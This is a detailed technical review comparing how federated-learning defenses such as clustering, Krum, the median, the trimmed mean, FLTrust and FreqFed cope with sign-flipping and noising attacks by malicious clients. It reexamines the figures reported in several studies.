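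The weights FoolsGold assigns depend on how similar the honest updates are. If their similarity is below about 0.4, every client gets full weight. If it is above about 0.64, the honest clients get no weight and the server averages only the attackers' updates. The noised clients get full weight in either case. FoolsGold compares only the output layer's updates, but this doesn't help because that layer has 5,130 parameters in a ten-class ResNet-18, enough to make independent noise vectors nearly perpendicular.

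FoolsGold's perfect score on sign-flipping also applies only to flipped models. Flipped updates are exactly as similar to one another as honest updates, so in this example FoolsGold would give all 20 clients the same weight, leaving only a tenth of the round's honest progress.

### A detection score that does not fit

FoolsGold's 0% on noising is hard to reconcile with the reported model accuracy. A 0% score would mean that FoolsGold rejected all 11 honest clients and accepted all nine attackers. This could happen if the honest updates were similar enough, but the global model would then be the average of the nine noised models, which scored 62.73%. The reported accuracy is 63.07%, the same to two decimals as that of the plain average of all 20 clients.

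If FoolsGold accepted every client, that would explain the accuracy, but the detection score should then be 55%, because 11 of the 20 labels would be right. Krauß and Dmitrienko do not comment on the mismatch.

It seems more likely that FoolsGold accepted every client, because in at least three of the paper's backdoor tests it also produced exactly the same scores as the undefended average. The 0% may then be the share of attackers caught, or a mistake. Under both readings, FoolsGold caught none of the noised clients, but they differ on whether it also rejected the honest ones.

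### Why FLAME's model is less accurate

FLAME identified every client correctly under both attacks, yet its models scored 2.58 and 0.97 points below the average of the honest clients. In both tests, the new model also scored below the 62.99% of the model that started the round. Under noising, the server would have done better with no defense.

The cause is almost certainly the Gaussian noise that FLAME adds to the combined model. FLAME also caps each update's length at the median of all 20, but that step should have had little effect here. If the nine malicious updates are all longer than the honest ones, the median falls between the two longest honest updates, so the cap shortens at most one honest update, and only slightly.

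The gap between 60.99% and 62.60% probably doesn't mean that FLAME copes better with noising than with sign-flipping. By the same reasoning, it accepted the same 11 clients, used the same length limit and added the same amount of noise in both tests, so the scores would differ only because of the random draw of that noise. FLAME also scored exactly 60.99% in a third test, in which it correctly identified nine clients that had trained on randomly relabeled images. Krauß and Dmitrienko fixed the random seed, so FLAME may have drawn identical noise in the two tests where it scored 60.99%. The noising attack uses random numbers of its own, which could have changed the draw.

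### The four mistakes of plain clustering

A detection accuracy of 80% means four wrong labels out of 20. Those four could be attackers that HDBSCAN accepted, honest clients that it rejected, or a mix of both.

Accepting four attackers would undo most of the benefit of rejecting the other five. The server would average 15 clients instead of 20, diluting the remaining noise less. The standard deviation of the noise left in the model would be √4/15 (0.133) of one client's, compared with 0.15 without a defense. Expected damage grows with the square of this ratio, so about 79% of the damage would remain, and the model would score around 63.2%.

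The actual score was 63.48%, which suggests that HDBSCAN mainly rejected honest clients. The evidence is weak because the difference is only about 30 test images. But rejecting honest clients would also explain why FLAME did better with the same distances and the same algorithm. FLAME accepts only a group of at least 11 clients, so it cannot keep a tight group of seven honest clients and reject the other four.

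### Tests with other versions of the attacks

Four other studies tested clustering defenses under quite different conditions.

| Study | Malicious clients | Client data | What flipping reverses | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauß and Dmitrienko | 9 of 20 | IID | The whole model | Added to the model |
| Li and colleagues | 5 of 20 | IID and non-IID | Every training step | Added, mean 0.1, σ = 0.32 |
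| Xu and colleagues | 10 of 50 | Mainly IID | The gradient, unscaled | Added, mean 0, σ = 0.5 |
| Fereidooni and colleagues | 49% | Mildly non-IID | Not tested | Arbitrary values as updates |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | 5 of 10 | IID | The update, as defined | Added, mean 0.25, σ = 1 |

Only Krauß and Dmitrienko, and Xu and colleagues, measured which clients the defenses accepted. For the other three studies, readers have to infer detection success from the accuracy of the global model.

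### Hundreds of rounds instead of one

Li and colleagues, who proposed ClippedClustering, trained models under attack from start to finish and compared their defense with plain two-group clustering by cosine distance. In half of their settings, each client took 50 training steps per round for 600 rounds; in the other half, it sent the gradient from a single step each round for 6,000 rounds. The figures below are test accuracies in percent.

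| Setting | No attack, clipped | Flipping, plain | Flipping, clipped | Noise, plain | Noise, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 steps, IID | 98.15 | 9.74 | 97.83 | 10.28 | 97.99 |
| MNIST, 50 steps, non-IID | 96.48 | 9.58 | 93.80 | 9.80 | 93.56 |
| MNIST, 1 step, IID | 97.04 | 95.26 | 95.50 | 11.35 | 92.71 |
| MNIST, 1 step, non-IID | 95.91 | 9.74 | 88.71 | 10.32 | 10.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 steps, IID | 79.71 | 10.00 | 78.01 | 10.00 | 78.82 |
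| CIFAR-10, 50 steps, non-IID | 62.52 | 10.23 | 24.31 | 10.00 | 48.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 step, IID | 81.58 | 61.89 | 77.94 | 10.00 | 73.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 step, non-IID | 76.83 | 24.77 | 52.37 | 10.00 | 20.28 |

Plain clustering failed in all eight settings under noise and in five of them under flipping. This seems to contradict the perfect scores above, especially for IID clients that take 50 steps. Li and colleagues found that honest updates in that setting point in almost the same direction, which should make attackers easy to separate.

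The number of rounds probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a defense excludes every attacker in 99.5% of rounds. It will almost certainly pass a one-round test, but over 600 rounds it will fail three times on average. If the attackers' updates are large enough, one failure can ruin the model. The next round then starts from that ruined model, and the honest clients' updates may no longer resemble one another.

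The success of ClippedClustering supports this account. Clipping doesn't affect the grouping, so both defenses would sort the clients the same way until the first mistake. But a mistake does little damage when the updates are clipped. On IID data with 50 steps, ClippedClustering stayed within two points of its accuracy without an attack.

The flipping attack was also different. A client that reverses each of its 50 training steps keeps moving toward larger errors, where the gradients can become very large, so its update may be much longer than an honest one. The attackers' updates may also diverge from each other, because each attacker trains on its own data. Clustering that must form two groups could then separate only the most unusual attacker and leave the rest with the honest clients, as in the earlier example with noise.

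In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with IID data and 50 steps, even a single malicious client out of 20 defeated plain clustering under either attack. The algorithm has to split the clients into groups, and in some rounds the client that differs most from the rest may be an honest one.

Flipping did less harm when clients sent single gradients, but plain clustering contributed little to this. On IID CIFAR-10 data, plain clustering reached a final accuracy of 61.89%, compared with 57.62% for a plain average. Li and colleagues found that single gradients from honest clients vary widely in direction, and many pairs have a negative cosine similarity, so a flipped gradient doesn't stand out much.

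### SignGuard against unscaled flipping and strong noise

Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard on three image datasets and on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. In the sign-flipping attack, malicious clients reversed their gradients without enlarging them. With ten of 50 clients malicious, a plain average makes 40% less progress than it would if all clients were honest. The table gives each model's best accuracy during training, in percent, so it would not show a collapse near the end.

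| Dataset | No attack or defense | Flipping, no defense | Flipping, SignGuard | Flipping, SignGuard-Sim | Noise, no defense | Noise, SignGuard | Noise, SignGuard-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.23 | 98.42 | 99.13 | 99.06 | 90.48 | 98.97 | 99.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.51 | 86.68 | 88.69 | 89.08 | 31.83 | 89.32 | 89.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.16 | 79.63 | 88.61 | 92.48 | 46.34 | 92.52 | 91.38 |
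| AG-News | 89.36 | 84.18 | 86.53 | 86.76 | 28.41 | 89.23 | 89.29 |

SignGuard countered the noise almost completely, but this noise was very easy to detect. In a network with 11 million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a length of about 1,660. SignGuard's length filter would have rejected the noised gradients unless the median length were above about 550, so it could have handled this attack without clustering.

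Flipping was harder to detect than noising because a flipped gradient has the same length as an honest one. We can learn little from the MNIST result, since the undefended model lost less than a point of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because SignGuard's acceptance rates, given earlier, come from that dataset. From those rates, we can use the formula for flipped updates to calculate the share of honest progress left after the attack.

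| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Honest progress left | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 79.63% |
| SignGuard | 0.75 | 88.61% |
| SignGuard-Dist | 0.85 | 91.69% |
| SignGuard-Sim | 0.94 | 92.48% |
| None, and no attack | 1 | 93.16% |

Accuracy rises as more of the training progress survives, which is good evidence that the flipped gradients that got past the clustering defense caused most of the remaining damage.

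Detection accuracy can be misleading. SignGuard-Sim accepted 76% of the honest gradients and rejected 90% of the flipped ones, so it labeled about 79% of clients correctly. A server that accepted everyone would score 80%, because only a fifth of the clients were malicious. Yet SignGuard-Sim recovered nearly all of the accuracy the model had lost to the attack. With IID data, rejecting an honest client wastes some work but loses little information, because the other clients supply similar gradients, while accepting a flipped gradient cancels the work of an honest client.

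SignGuard did worst on AG-News, where SignGuard-Sim recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to flipping. SignGuard-Dist did slightly better, at 87.30%. SignGuard-Sim probably let through more flipped gradients on this dataset or rejected too many honest ones. Losing ten clients' honest data can't explain its result, because it reached 89.29% when the same number of clients added noise.

### Clustering works best with a limit on length

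Xu and colleagues also tested SignGuard-Sim on CIFAR-10 with different parts switched on and off. The malicious clients multiplied their flipped gradients by 100 when the server had no limit on length, and by 3, the most the length filter allows, when the server used that filter.

| Parts in use | Accuracy under enlarged flipping |
|---|---|
| Clustering only | 25.29% |
| Length filter only | 44.48% |
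| Clustering and length filter | 92.43% |
| Clustering and shortening of long gradients | 93.02% |
| All three | 93.16% |

Neither clustering nor the length filter was enough by itself, but together they nearly matched training without an attack. Enlarging the flipped gradients doesn't affect the clustering, so based on the acceptance rates in the previous test, it should still accept about 10% of them, or one per round on average. At 100 times the normal length, that one gradient outweighs the 31 honest ones that the server accepts, and the model moves backward about twice as fast as it would normally move forward. If the server shortens the gradient to normal length, the model makes about 94% of its normal progress.

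This agrees with the results for ClippedClustering, although the two research groups used different features, clustering algorithms and networks. Clustering removes most of the malicious updates, and the limit on update length keeps the occasional mistake from doing much harm.

### When about half the clients are malicious

Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed against the arbitrary updates described earlier. They made 49% of the clients malicious, which is close to the most that a defense based on an honest majority can tolerate. Each client drew 70% of its data from all classes and the rest from a single class.

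| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defense | Attack, FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.0% | 31.2% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 98.7% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| EMNIST | 81.4% | 23.1% | 81.2% |

FreqFed lost at most half a point, so it must have excluded nearly all of the damaging updates. If the random values were large and independent, excluding them was fairly easy. The honest models all contain the same global model, so their low frequencies are similar, while models dominated by random values would resemble neither the honest models nor one another.

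FreqFed should also catch flipped models, though Fereidooni and colleagues did not test this. Reversing the sign of every parameter reverses the sign of every frequency coefficient, so a flipped model's cosine distance from the honest models would be nearly 2. The test doesn't show whether FreqFed can detect flipped updates.

Kritharakis and colleagues made five of their ten clients malicious. They report that their loss-based clustering consistently beat the plain average and four robust aggregation rules under sign-flipping, noising and label-flipping. This comparison favors their method because their server has trusted data, while the four robust rules rely on an honest majority, which this experiment lacks. A comparison with another defense that uses trusted data would be more informative.

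Flipping may also become harder for this method to detect as training goes on. Suppose an honest update lowers the loss on the trusted data by 0.01. The flipped update raises it by about 0.01, so the two models' losses differ by about 0.02. Late in training, honest updates lower the loss by less, and this gap could become smaller than the ordinary variation among honest models. Detection mistakes would also matter less by then, because the updates are small.

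### How far the results carry

The studies agree that when client data are IID and malicious updates are far longer than honest ones, defenses that combine clustering with a check or limit on length usually keep the model within a few percentage points of its normal accuracy. The main exception is ClippedClustering on single gradients, where noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about eight points. There is much less evidence on flipping an update without enlarging it. The only measured detection rates for this version come from SignGuard, whose best variant still accepted a tenth of the flipped gradients.

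The perfect scores from Krauß and Dmitrienko also rest on less data than they seem to. The algorithm sorts all 20 clients together, so a score of 100% is closer to one success than to 20. A defense that failed in every third round would still pass such a test two times out of three. They repeated some of their experiments with three other random seeds and found similar results, which helps a little. They also ran defenses for 100 consecutive rounds, but against backdoors rather than these two attacks.

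Every experiment was a simulation, and the three studies that tested sign-flipping over many rounds used at most 50 clients. Most experiments used small images. AG-News was the only text dataset used to test both attacks, and SignGuard's protection against sign-flipping was weakest there. This result comes from one dataset and one network, but it is a reason not to assume that image results carry over to the keyboard models that phones train.

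Each of the five papers also introduces its own defense, which did well in that paper's tests. The results for competing defenses are more independent, but they depend on how carefully the testers configured those defenses. For example, Krauß and Dmitrienko found that when malicious clients trained on randomly relabeled images, FLAME caught all of them and lost 2.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a similar test by Fereidooni and colleagues, FLAME lost about 12 points. The second test had slightly more attackers and less uniform data, which may explain the gap, but different FLAME settings may also explain it.

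Settings also matter for the new defenses. Krauß and Dmitrienko used a significance threshold of 0.0001 for MESAS when the data were IID, 0.001 when each client's data was skewed toward certain classes, and 0.03 when the data also differed between clients. They could choose the right value because they had divided the data themselves. The operator of a real server cannot see the clients' data and would have to guess the threshold.

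## Why do some defenses end with a model that only guesses?

In the same attacked CIFAR-10 round, Krauß and Dmitrienko tested seven defenses that do not cluster the clients. Nine of the 20 clients were malicious. Sign-flipping again means parameter flipping.

| Defense | Flipping: detection accuracy | Flipping: model accuracy | Noising: detection accuracy | Noising: model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
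| Clipping | – | 10.00% | – | 63.58% |
| Clipping with added noise | – | 10.00% | – | 57.81% |
| Trimmed mean | – | 10.00% | – | 63.27% |
| Median | – | 10.00% | – | 51.53% |
| FLTrust | 20% | 26.97% | 35% | 63.32% |
| Krum | 50% | 58.38% | 50% | 58.38% |
| Multi-Krum | 75% | 64.15% | 75% | 64.15% |
| Average of honest clients only | – | 63.57% | – | 63.57% |

Krauß and Dmitrienko call a model with 10% accuracy a "naïve model". The global model started the round at 62.99%, so under four of the seven defenses it lost everything it had learned. Those four keep every client and try to limit each one's influence, while Krum and Multi-Krum discard clients. That difference matters, but some of the failures are also due to the settings.

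### Clipping shortens an update but does not turn it

This defense shortens any update longer than a limit L, as ClippedClustering does, but then averages all of them.

Limiting the length of updates does nothing against a plain update flip, which leaves the update at its usual size, as *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* points out. It does help when attackers also enlarge the flipped updates, because cutting these to the length of honest updates means that nine attackers out of 20 clients reduce the round's progress to about a tenth of normal instead of reversing it.

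In the earlier example of parameter flipping, the global model has a length of 10, an honest update has a length of 1, and a flipped model amounts to an update of length 20 pointing almost straight at zero. After clipping, the nine attackers together shorten the global model by 0.45 × L.

| Limit L | Global model lost in one round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 (clips almost nothing) | 90% |

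A limit near the length of an honest update should therefore keep the model working through a single round. But the damage would add up, and at L = 1 the attackers could erase the whole model in about 22 rounds if honest training repaired none of it.

A drop in accuracy to 10.00% in one round suggests that the clipping limit was loose or that clipping missed some part of the model. Krauß and Dmitrienko do not state their limit. Clipping did shorten some updates in other tests, since it raised accuracy under noising from 63.07% to 63.58%.

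The second version of the defense adds Gaussian noise to the combined model after clipping. Under the model-noising attack, this version did about ten times as much damage as the attack.

In the study that introduced ClippedClustering, Li and colleagues tested a related rule called centered clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result away from the previous round's combined update. On CIFAR-10 with IID data and 50 training steps per round, centered clipping was vulnerable to sign-flipping even with one malicious client in 20. A single client can't do that much harm if its update is kept to the length of an honest one, so this limit was probably too loose as well.

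### A trimmed mean has to trim enough

The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest. All the malicious values may fall at the same end of the sorted list, so k has to be at least the number of attackers.

The flipped values of a parameter all lie on the same side of the honest ones. If the honest clients have a value near 0.5, all nine attackers send something near −0.5. Krauß and Dmitrienko trimmed 5% from each end, which is one value out of 20. The remaining ten honest values and eight flipped ones average to (10 − 8)/18, or 11%, of the honest value, compared with 10% for a plain average.

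| Values trimmed from each end | Share of the honest value left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 9 | Nearly all |

The trimmed mean scored 10.00% because it was set to trim only one value from each end, which was too few to protect against nine attackers.

### How far can a minority drag a median?

Trimming nine values from each end leaves the two in the middle, and their average is the median. With 11 honest values and nine flipped ones, both middle values are honest, but they are the honest values closest to the flipped ones. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the median lies about 1.3 standard deviations from the honest average. An honest client could have sent any one such value, but the error is a problem because it pulls toward zero in every parameter at once.

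The geometric median works on whole updates. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, so each client pulls on it with equal force, regardless of distance. The table shows how far attackers can move each of the two medians by placing their updates far away on one side. Distances are measured in units of the honest clients' spread, which is the standard deviation for a single parameter, or a typical honest client's distance from the honest average for whole updates.

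| Malicious share | Median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 45% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Most of the damage comes close to the 50% limit. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a worst-case version for any attack: the median's error is at most

2 × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the honest spread, where f of the n clients are malicious. That gives 3 for five attackers in 20 and 11 for nine. The same paper proves that no combining rule can give such a guarantee once half the clients are malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) derives the same factor under a different definition of robustness, where it also grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

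### Does that explain the median's 10%?

A shift of 1.3 spreads toward zero probably doesn't reduce accuracy to 10.00% by itself. A single honest client's model lies about one spread from the honest average, and in this test such models scored about six points below the combined honest model. Damage grows with the square of the distance, so a shift of 1.3 spreads should lower accuracy by 11 or 12 points, to about 52%. Shifting every parameter toward zero may do more harm than a random shift of the same length, but it would have to lower accuracy by about another 42 points to reach 10.00%.

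When a parameter is small compared with the spread among honest clients' values, the flipped and honest values overlap, and the median shrinks the parameter to about a tenth of its size, just as a plain average does. If most of the important parameters were this small, a model trained with the median could end up only guessing.

That is possible here because the clients trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks parameters toward zero at every step. At the published settings, a client takes 400 steps per round, and decay alone shrinks a parameter by about 18% over those steps unless training on the data offsets it. After 50 rounds, many parameters may be tiny. Counting how many are smaller than their spread across clients would show whether this happened.

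Another explanation would cover all four collapses. PyTorch, which Krauß and Dmitrienko used, stores batch normalization's means and variances separately from the parameters that training adjusts. If the attackers flipped these stored values too, and the server's code applied clipping, trimming or the median only to the trainable parameters and averaged the rest, every stored variance would shrink to about a tenth under all four rules. Krum and Multi-Krum would avoid this problem because they discard everything a rejected client sends.

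This is a guess about the code, but the median's other scores give it some support. In the backdoor tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the median usually scored about 10 to 14 points below a plain average. The gap was only half a point with SqueezeNet and 0.2 points with a small convolutional network, neither of which normally uses batch normalization. Running the flipping attack on SqueezeNet would be a simple way to test the guess.

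The same pattern explains the 51.53% under noising. The median scored between about 45% and 55% under every attack except sign-flipping, so noise was not the main cause. The median also does not lose this much in every setting. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it scored 80.74% on CIFAR-10 with no attack and IID data, slightly above the plain average.

### Models that never start learning

A model can also score 10% because it never learned anything. A network with random starting parameters can only guess, and if the flipped updates cancel the honest ones in every round, its parameters don't change. In a table of final accuracies, it looks the same as a model that learned and was then ruined by the attack.

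When a quarter of the clients are malicious, their flipped updates must be three times as long as honest ones to cancel the honest clients' progress. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the attackers reversed all 50 training steps from the first round on, so they could easily send updates that long, and a plain average ended at 10.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reversing a single gradient can't make it longer, so when clients sent single gradients instead, half the progress survived and the model learned.

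The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with IID data, 50 steps and five malicious clients out of 20.

| Rule | No attack | Flipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80.19% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| Centered clipping | 80.01% | 10.00% | 24.71% |
| Geometric median | 72.93% | 10.00% | 71.92% |
| Krum | 72.04% | 70.41% | 71.92% |
| Trimmed mean | 80.76% | 66.52% | 73.08% |
| Median | 80.74% | 73.86% | 75.43% |

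The median and trimmed mean still produced working models here, as they should with a malicious share of 25%. *SpectralKrum* reports that the trimmed mean, geometric median and Multi-Krum also reached high accuracy under sign-flipping with only two attackers. In the same test, the accuracy of DnC-Cluster, a cluster-based defense, fell to chance level early and stayed there, so defenses that cluster can also end with a model that only guesses.

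The geometric median's 10.00% accuracy is harder to explain, because five attackers should move it by only about a third of the spread among honest updates. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server has to approximate it step by step. An approximation that starts from the plain average and stops too soon could fail when some updates are enormous. AutoGM, a weighted variant of the geometric median, reached 71.40% in the same test, which also suggests that the computation caused the failure.

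In *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, Li and colleagues, a different group, found the geometric median more useful. They trained a classifier for 62 kinds of handwritten character, using 20 writers per round as clients, and 30% of the clients flipped the signs of their models. The geometric median did better than Krum and the trimmed mean, which they say work poorly on non-IID data. But a detector that rejected unusual models beat the geometric median by at least ten points and almost matched training without attackers. The detector had an advantage because the server had trained it beforehand on models from earlier rounds.

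*Fall of Empires* proves that attackers can give the median the wrong sign if they know the honest updates and send values below all of them wherever the honest average is positive. With nine attackers in 20, the median has the wrong sign wherever the honest average is smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations. According to the paper, the attack gets easier as training nears its end, because the average update shrinks while the random differences between clients remain. A client that only flips its own update cannot place its values beyond the honest ones as reliably.

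Some defenses produce a model that only guesses even when nobody attacks. In Li and colleagues' test with single gradients, strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data and no malicious clients, Krum and the median both ended at 10.00% accuracy, while a plain average reached 81.15%. The trimmed mean reached 80.98%, but its scores on MNIST without attackers match the plain average's to two decimals in all four settings, so it probably trimmed nothing in the CIFAR-10 test.

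Suppose only three of 20 clients have pictures of trucks, and some parameter matters only for recognizing trucks. The other 17 clients send values near zero for it, so the median is near zero and the model doesn't learn to recognize trucks. If only a few clients have examples of each class, the model may learn almost nothing. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the median, the geometric median and Krum can fail to reach the best solution on simple problems that ordinary averaging solves, even if every client is honest and no matter how many clients there are.

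### Krum's low detection score and working model

Krum selects one client's update and discards the others. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, where n is the number of clients and f is the expected number of attackers. It then picks the update with the lowest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

With 20 clients and nine attackers, Krum counts each client's nine nearest neighbors. An honest client has ten other honest clients, but a flipped client has only eight other flipped ones, so its ninth neighbor must be honest. The distance between the two groups is very large when attackers flip their models. If they flip their updates instead, the totals in the earlier example would be 9 for an honest client and 11 for a flipped one, and ordinary differences between clients might give the flipped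 client the lower total.

Krum's detection accuracy was 50% in Krauß and Dmitrienko's test because it is designed to keep only one client. It rejected all nine attackers and kept one honest client, so it labeled ten of the 20 clients correctly. Multi-Krum also rejected all nine attackers but kept six honest clients, so it labeled 15 correctly, or 75%.

Krum's model still fell from 62.99% to 58.38% because it was one client's model and had lost the benefit of averaging. It scored exactly 58.38% in five of the nine attack tests, almost certainly because Krum picked the same honest client each time. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), Krum's average error and its variation were also identical under three different untargeted attacks.

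Multi-Krum reached 64.15% accuracy, higher than every clustering defense, including those with perfect detection. It classified only 58 more test images correctly than averaging all 11 honest clients did, so the lead may be luck. But the result shows that with IID data, a defense can reject five of 11 honest clients in a single round without losing accuracy.

### FLTrust depends on what it compares

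FLTrust uses a small trusted dataset, which had 100 images in this test. The server trains its own model on these images and gives each client a weight based partly on the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's. If the similarity is negative, the weight is zero. Krauß and Dmitrienko counted a client with zero weight as rejected.

A score of 20% under sign-flipping means the defense labeled four clients correctly. At least five attackers therefore kept some influence on the model, and at least seven honest clients had none.

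Weight decay may also explain this result. It pulls the server's update slightly toward zero, and a flipped model is equivalent to an update that points almost exactly toward zero, so the two could have a slightly positive cosine similarity. Honest clients had little advantage because the weights in most of the experiments were only 0.001 to 0.03. FLTrust should do better against flipped updates, which point away from the server's update whenever honest updates point toward it.

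Under noising, FLTrust labeled only seven of 20 clients correctly, while accepting everyone would have got 11 right. Its model still reached 63.32%, a quarter of a point below the honest average. The undefended model had scored 63.07%, so the attack did little damage even without a defense.

In a longer backdoor experiment, FLTrust itself produced a naïve model. After round 45, it gave every client a weight of zero. Accuracy would have stayed the same if the server had then added nothing to the global model. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which was now zero, would explain the collapse. In the same experiment, the noise FLAME added stopped training at round five.

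### When half the clients are malicious

Kritharakis and colleagues compared the same rules with five malicious clients out of ten. No rule that relies only on the updates is guaranteed to work when half the clients are malicious. The figures are mean accuracies after the attack began.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, flipping | CIFAR-10, noise | MNIST, flipping | MNIST, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
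| Trimmed mean | 66.35% | 1.68% | 13.46% | 10.1% | 12.42% |
| Median | 66.37% | 2.34% | 14.18% | 9.98% | 12.55% |
| Krum | 60.31% | 59.19% | 59% | 97.5% | 97.48% |
| Multi-Krum | 66.64% | 65.46% | 65.37% | 98.26% | 98.31% |

The trimmed mean removed two values from each end, too few for five attackers. The median fails because, with five honest and five flipped values, one of the two middle values is malicious. If the attackers send negated copies of honest models, the two middle values roughly cancel, leaving the parameter near zero.

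Noise gets past the median less often. When all five noisy values for a parameter land on the same side of the honest ones, one of the two middle values is malicious. This attack's noise has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, so that happens for about 9% of parameters. The typical error over all parameters is about 0.05, a quarter of the random error with a plain average. But that error is as large as the biggest starting weights in an ordinary layer, so the model still fails. One more honest client would have made both middle values honest whenever the noise was large.

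Krum's 59% accuracy under sign-flipping is surprising. With ten clients and five attackers, Krum scores each client by its distance to only three neighbors, and every client, honest or not, has four others in its own group. Reversing the signs of a group of models leaves the distances between them unchanged, so exact mirror images should score as well as honest models. Krum would then pick an attacker in about half the rounds, and its accuracy could not stay that high.

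The malicious clients therefore probably didn't send mirror images. They may have reversed the gradient at every training step. Li and colleagues did this in their experiments, which Kritharakis and colleagues cite for this attack. The models of such clients move steadily away from the honest models and from one another, so Krum can reject them. Training toward larger errors would also explain the CIFAR-10 accuracies far below chance.

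The aircraft-engine study shows the same limit with four clients, two of them malicious, and a model that predicts a number instead of a class. With four clients, trimming one value from each end leaves the middle two, so the trimmed mean is the same as the median. Under a coordinated attack, both had an error of 84.03 in every run, the same as plain averaging. In tests of reversed gradients, their average error was 25.26 when the attacker doubled the reversed gradient and 25.76 when the attacker multiplied it by ten. The size of a malicious value hardly affects the median as long as the middle values come from honest clients.

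## When does clustering miss these attacks or reject honest clients?

Clustering works when honest updates resemble one another more than they resemble malicious ones. Differences between the clients' data weaken that resemblance.

### Honest clients with different data

For the earlier example with 20 clients, the table shows the ratio of the cosine distance between an honest and a malicious client to the cosine distance between two honest clients. Two honest updates have a cosine similarity of either 0.5, as before, or only 0.05. At a ratio of 1, distance alone couldn't be used to distinguish malicious clients from honest ones.

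| Attack | Comparing updates, similarity 0.5 | Comparing updates, similarity 0.05 | Comparing whole models, similarity 0.5 | Comparing whole models, similarity 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped update | 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Flipped parameters | 2.1 | 1.06 | 400 | 210 |
| Noise | 1.7 | 1.04 | 11 | 6 |

When clients' data differ this much, comparing updates by direction barely works against any of the attacks. Comparing whole models still detects flipped parameters and strong noise, because every honest model contains the same global model. A plain update flip is hard to detect with either comparison.

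Flipped parameters can even cause clustering to accept the attackers and reject honest clients. The attackers' updates remain almost identical while the honest ones scatter, so a density method that compares updates may find only one tight group, which consists of the malicious updates.

Li and colleagues' tests of ClippedClustering provide the best evidence on how the similarity of clients' data affects the defense under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks lowered the accuracy of models trained with ClippedClustering by at most eight points when the data was IID, but by 14 to 57 points when it was non-IID.

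Fereidooni and colleagues, by contrast, found that FreqFed kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 near 75% at every level of overlap they tested between clients' data, even when each client had images of only one class. However, the malicious clients in that test trained their models to make as many errors as possible while staying within a set distance of the honest models, rather than flipping signs or adding noise. The researchers tested random updates at only one level of overlap.

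FreqFed compares whole models, so it would probably also stay stable against flipped parameters and strong noise. Its stability is weaker evidence of how it would handle flipped updates. Honest models might agree more in their low frequencies than in their parameters as a whole, which would help. Measuring the cosine similarity of honest updates after the frequency filter would test this.

A second FreqFed experiment tested whether honest clients would split into several small groups and leave the attackers with the largest one. Each client's data came from a single class, and up to 49% of the clients sent identical or nearly identical backdoored models. The honest models still formed the largest group, and the backdoor never worked.

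Clustering clients by their updates did badly in a comparable test. Krauß and Dmitrienko gave each of 20 clients a random mix of classes, with some classes missing, and had nine of them plant a backdoor. Without a defense, the global model classified 38.72% of ordinary images correctly. Plain HDBSCAN on the updates lowered this to 20.85% and didn't remove the backdoor. Backdoors are meant to preserve accuracy on ordinary images, so most of the 18-point loss probably came from rejecting honest clients' updates. MESAS, using a significance threshold chosen for this kind of data, removed the backdoor and reached 37.52% accuracy.

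### When attackers reach half of the round

With ten honest and ten flipped updates, the updates form two mirror-image groups of equal size, and the server has no basis for choosing between them. When more than half the clients are attackers, accurate clustering does more harm than no clustering. If 12 of 20 clients flip their updates, a plain average moves the model backward at a fifth of its normal speed, while a defense that separates the two groups perfectly and averages only the larger one moves it backward at full speed.

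This limit doesn't apply to independent noise, because the noised clients don't form a group. If 12 of 20 clients add strong independent noise, the eight honest clients can still be the largest dense group. FLAME would reject that group for having fewer than 11 members, but a defense with a smaller minimum could keep it. If the 12 attackers all add the same noise, they form the largest group, and the defense keeps their updates instead.

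Zhang and colleagues tested defenses when more than half of the clients were malicious, up to 60% in each round, using attacks designed to resemble honest updates. The table gives accuracy on MNIST for their own defense, EnCAgg, which starts with a few clients known to be honest, and for two defenses that rely on clustering, DPFLA and FLGuardian.

| Defense | "A Little Is Enough" attack | Min-Max attack |
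|---|---|---|
| None | 88.79% | 87.55% |
| DPFLA | 77.55% | 72.60% |
| FLGuardian | 72.41% | 76.74% |
| EnCAgg | 97.91% | 97.78% |

The two defenses that look for a majority did worse than no defense. If the server knows that some clients are honest, it no longer has to trust the largest group. Under update flipping, one known honest client would in principle be enough to choose between the two mirror-image groups, since only the honest group's updates point the same way as that client's. On a news-recommendation task, EnCAgg's ranking score fell only from 65.25 with 5% of the clients malicious to 62.34 with 80% malicious, where guessing would score 50. Trusted data can serve the same purpose as known honest clients, as in the loss-based clustering of Kritharakis and colleagues.

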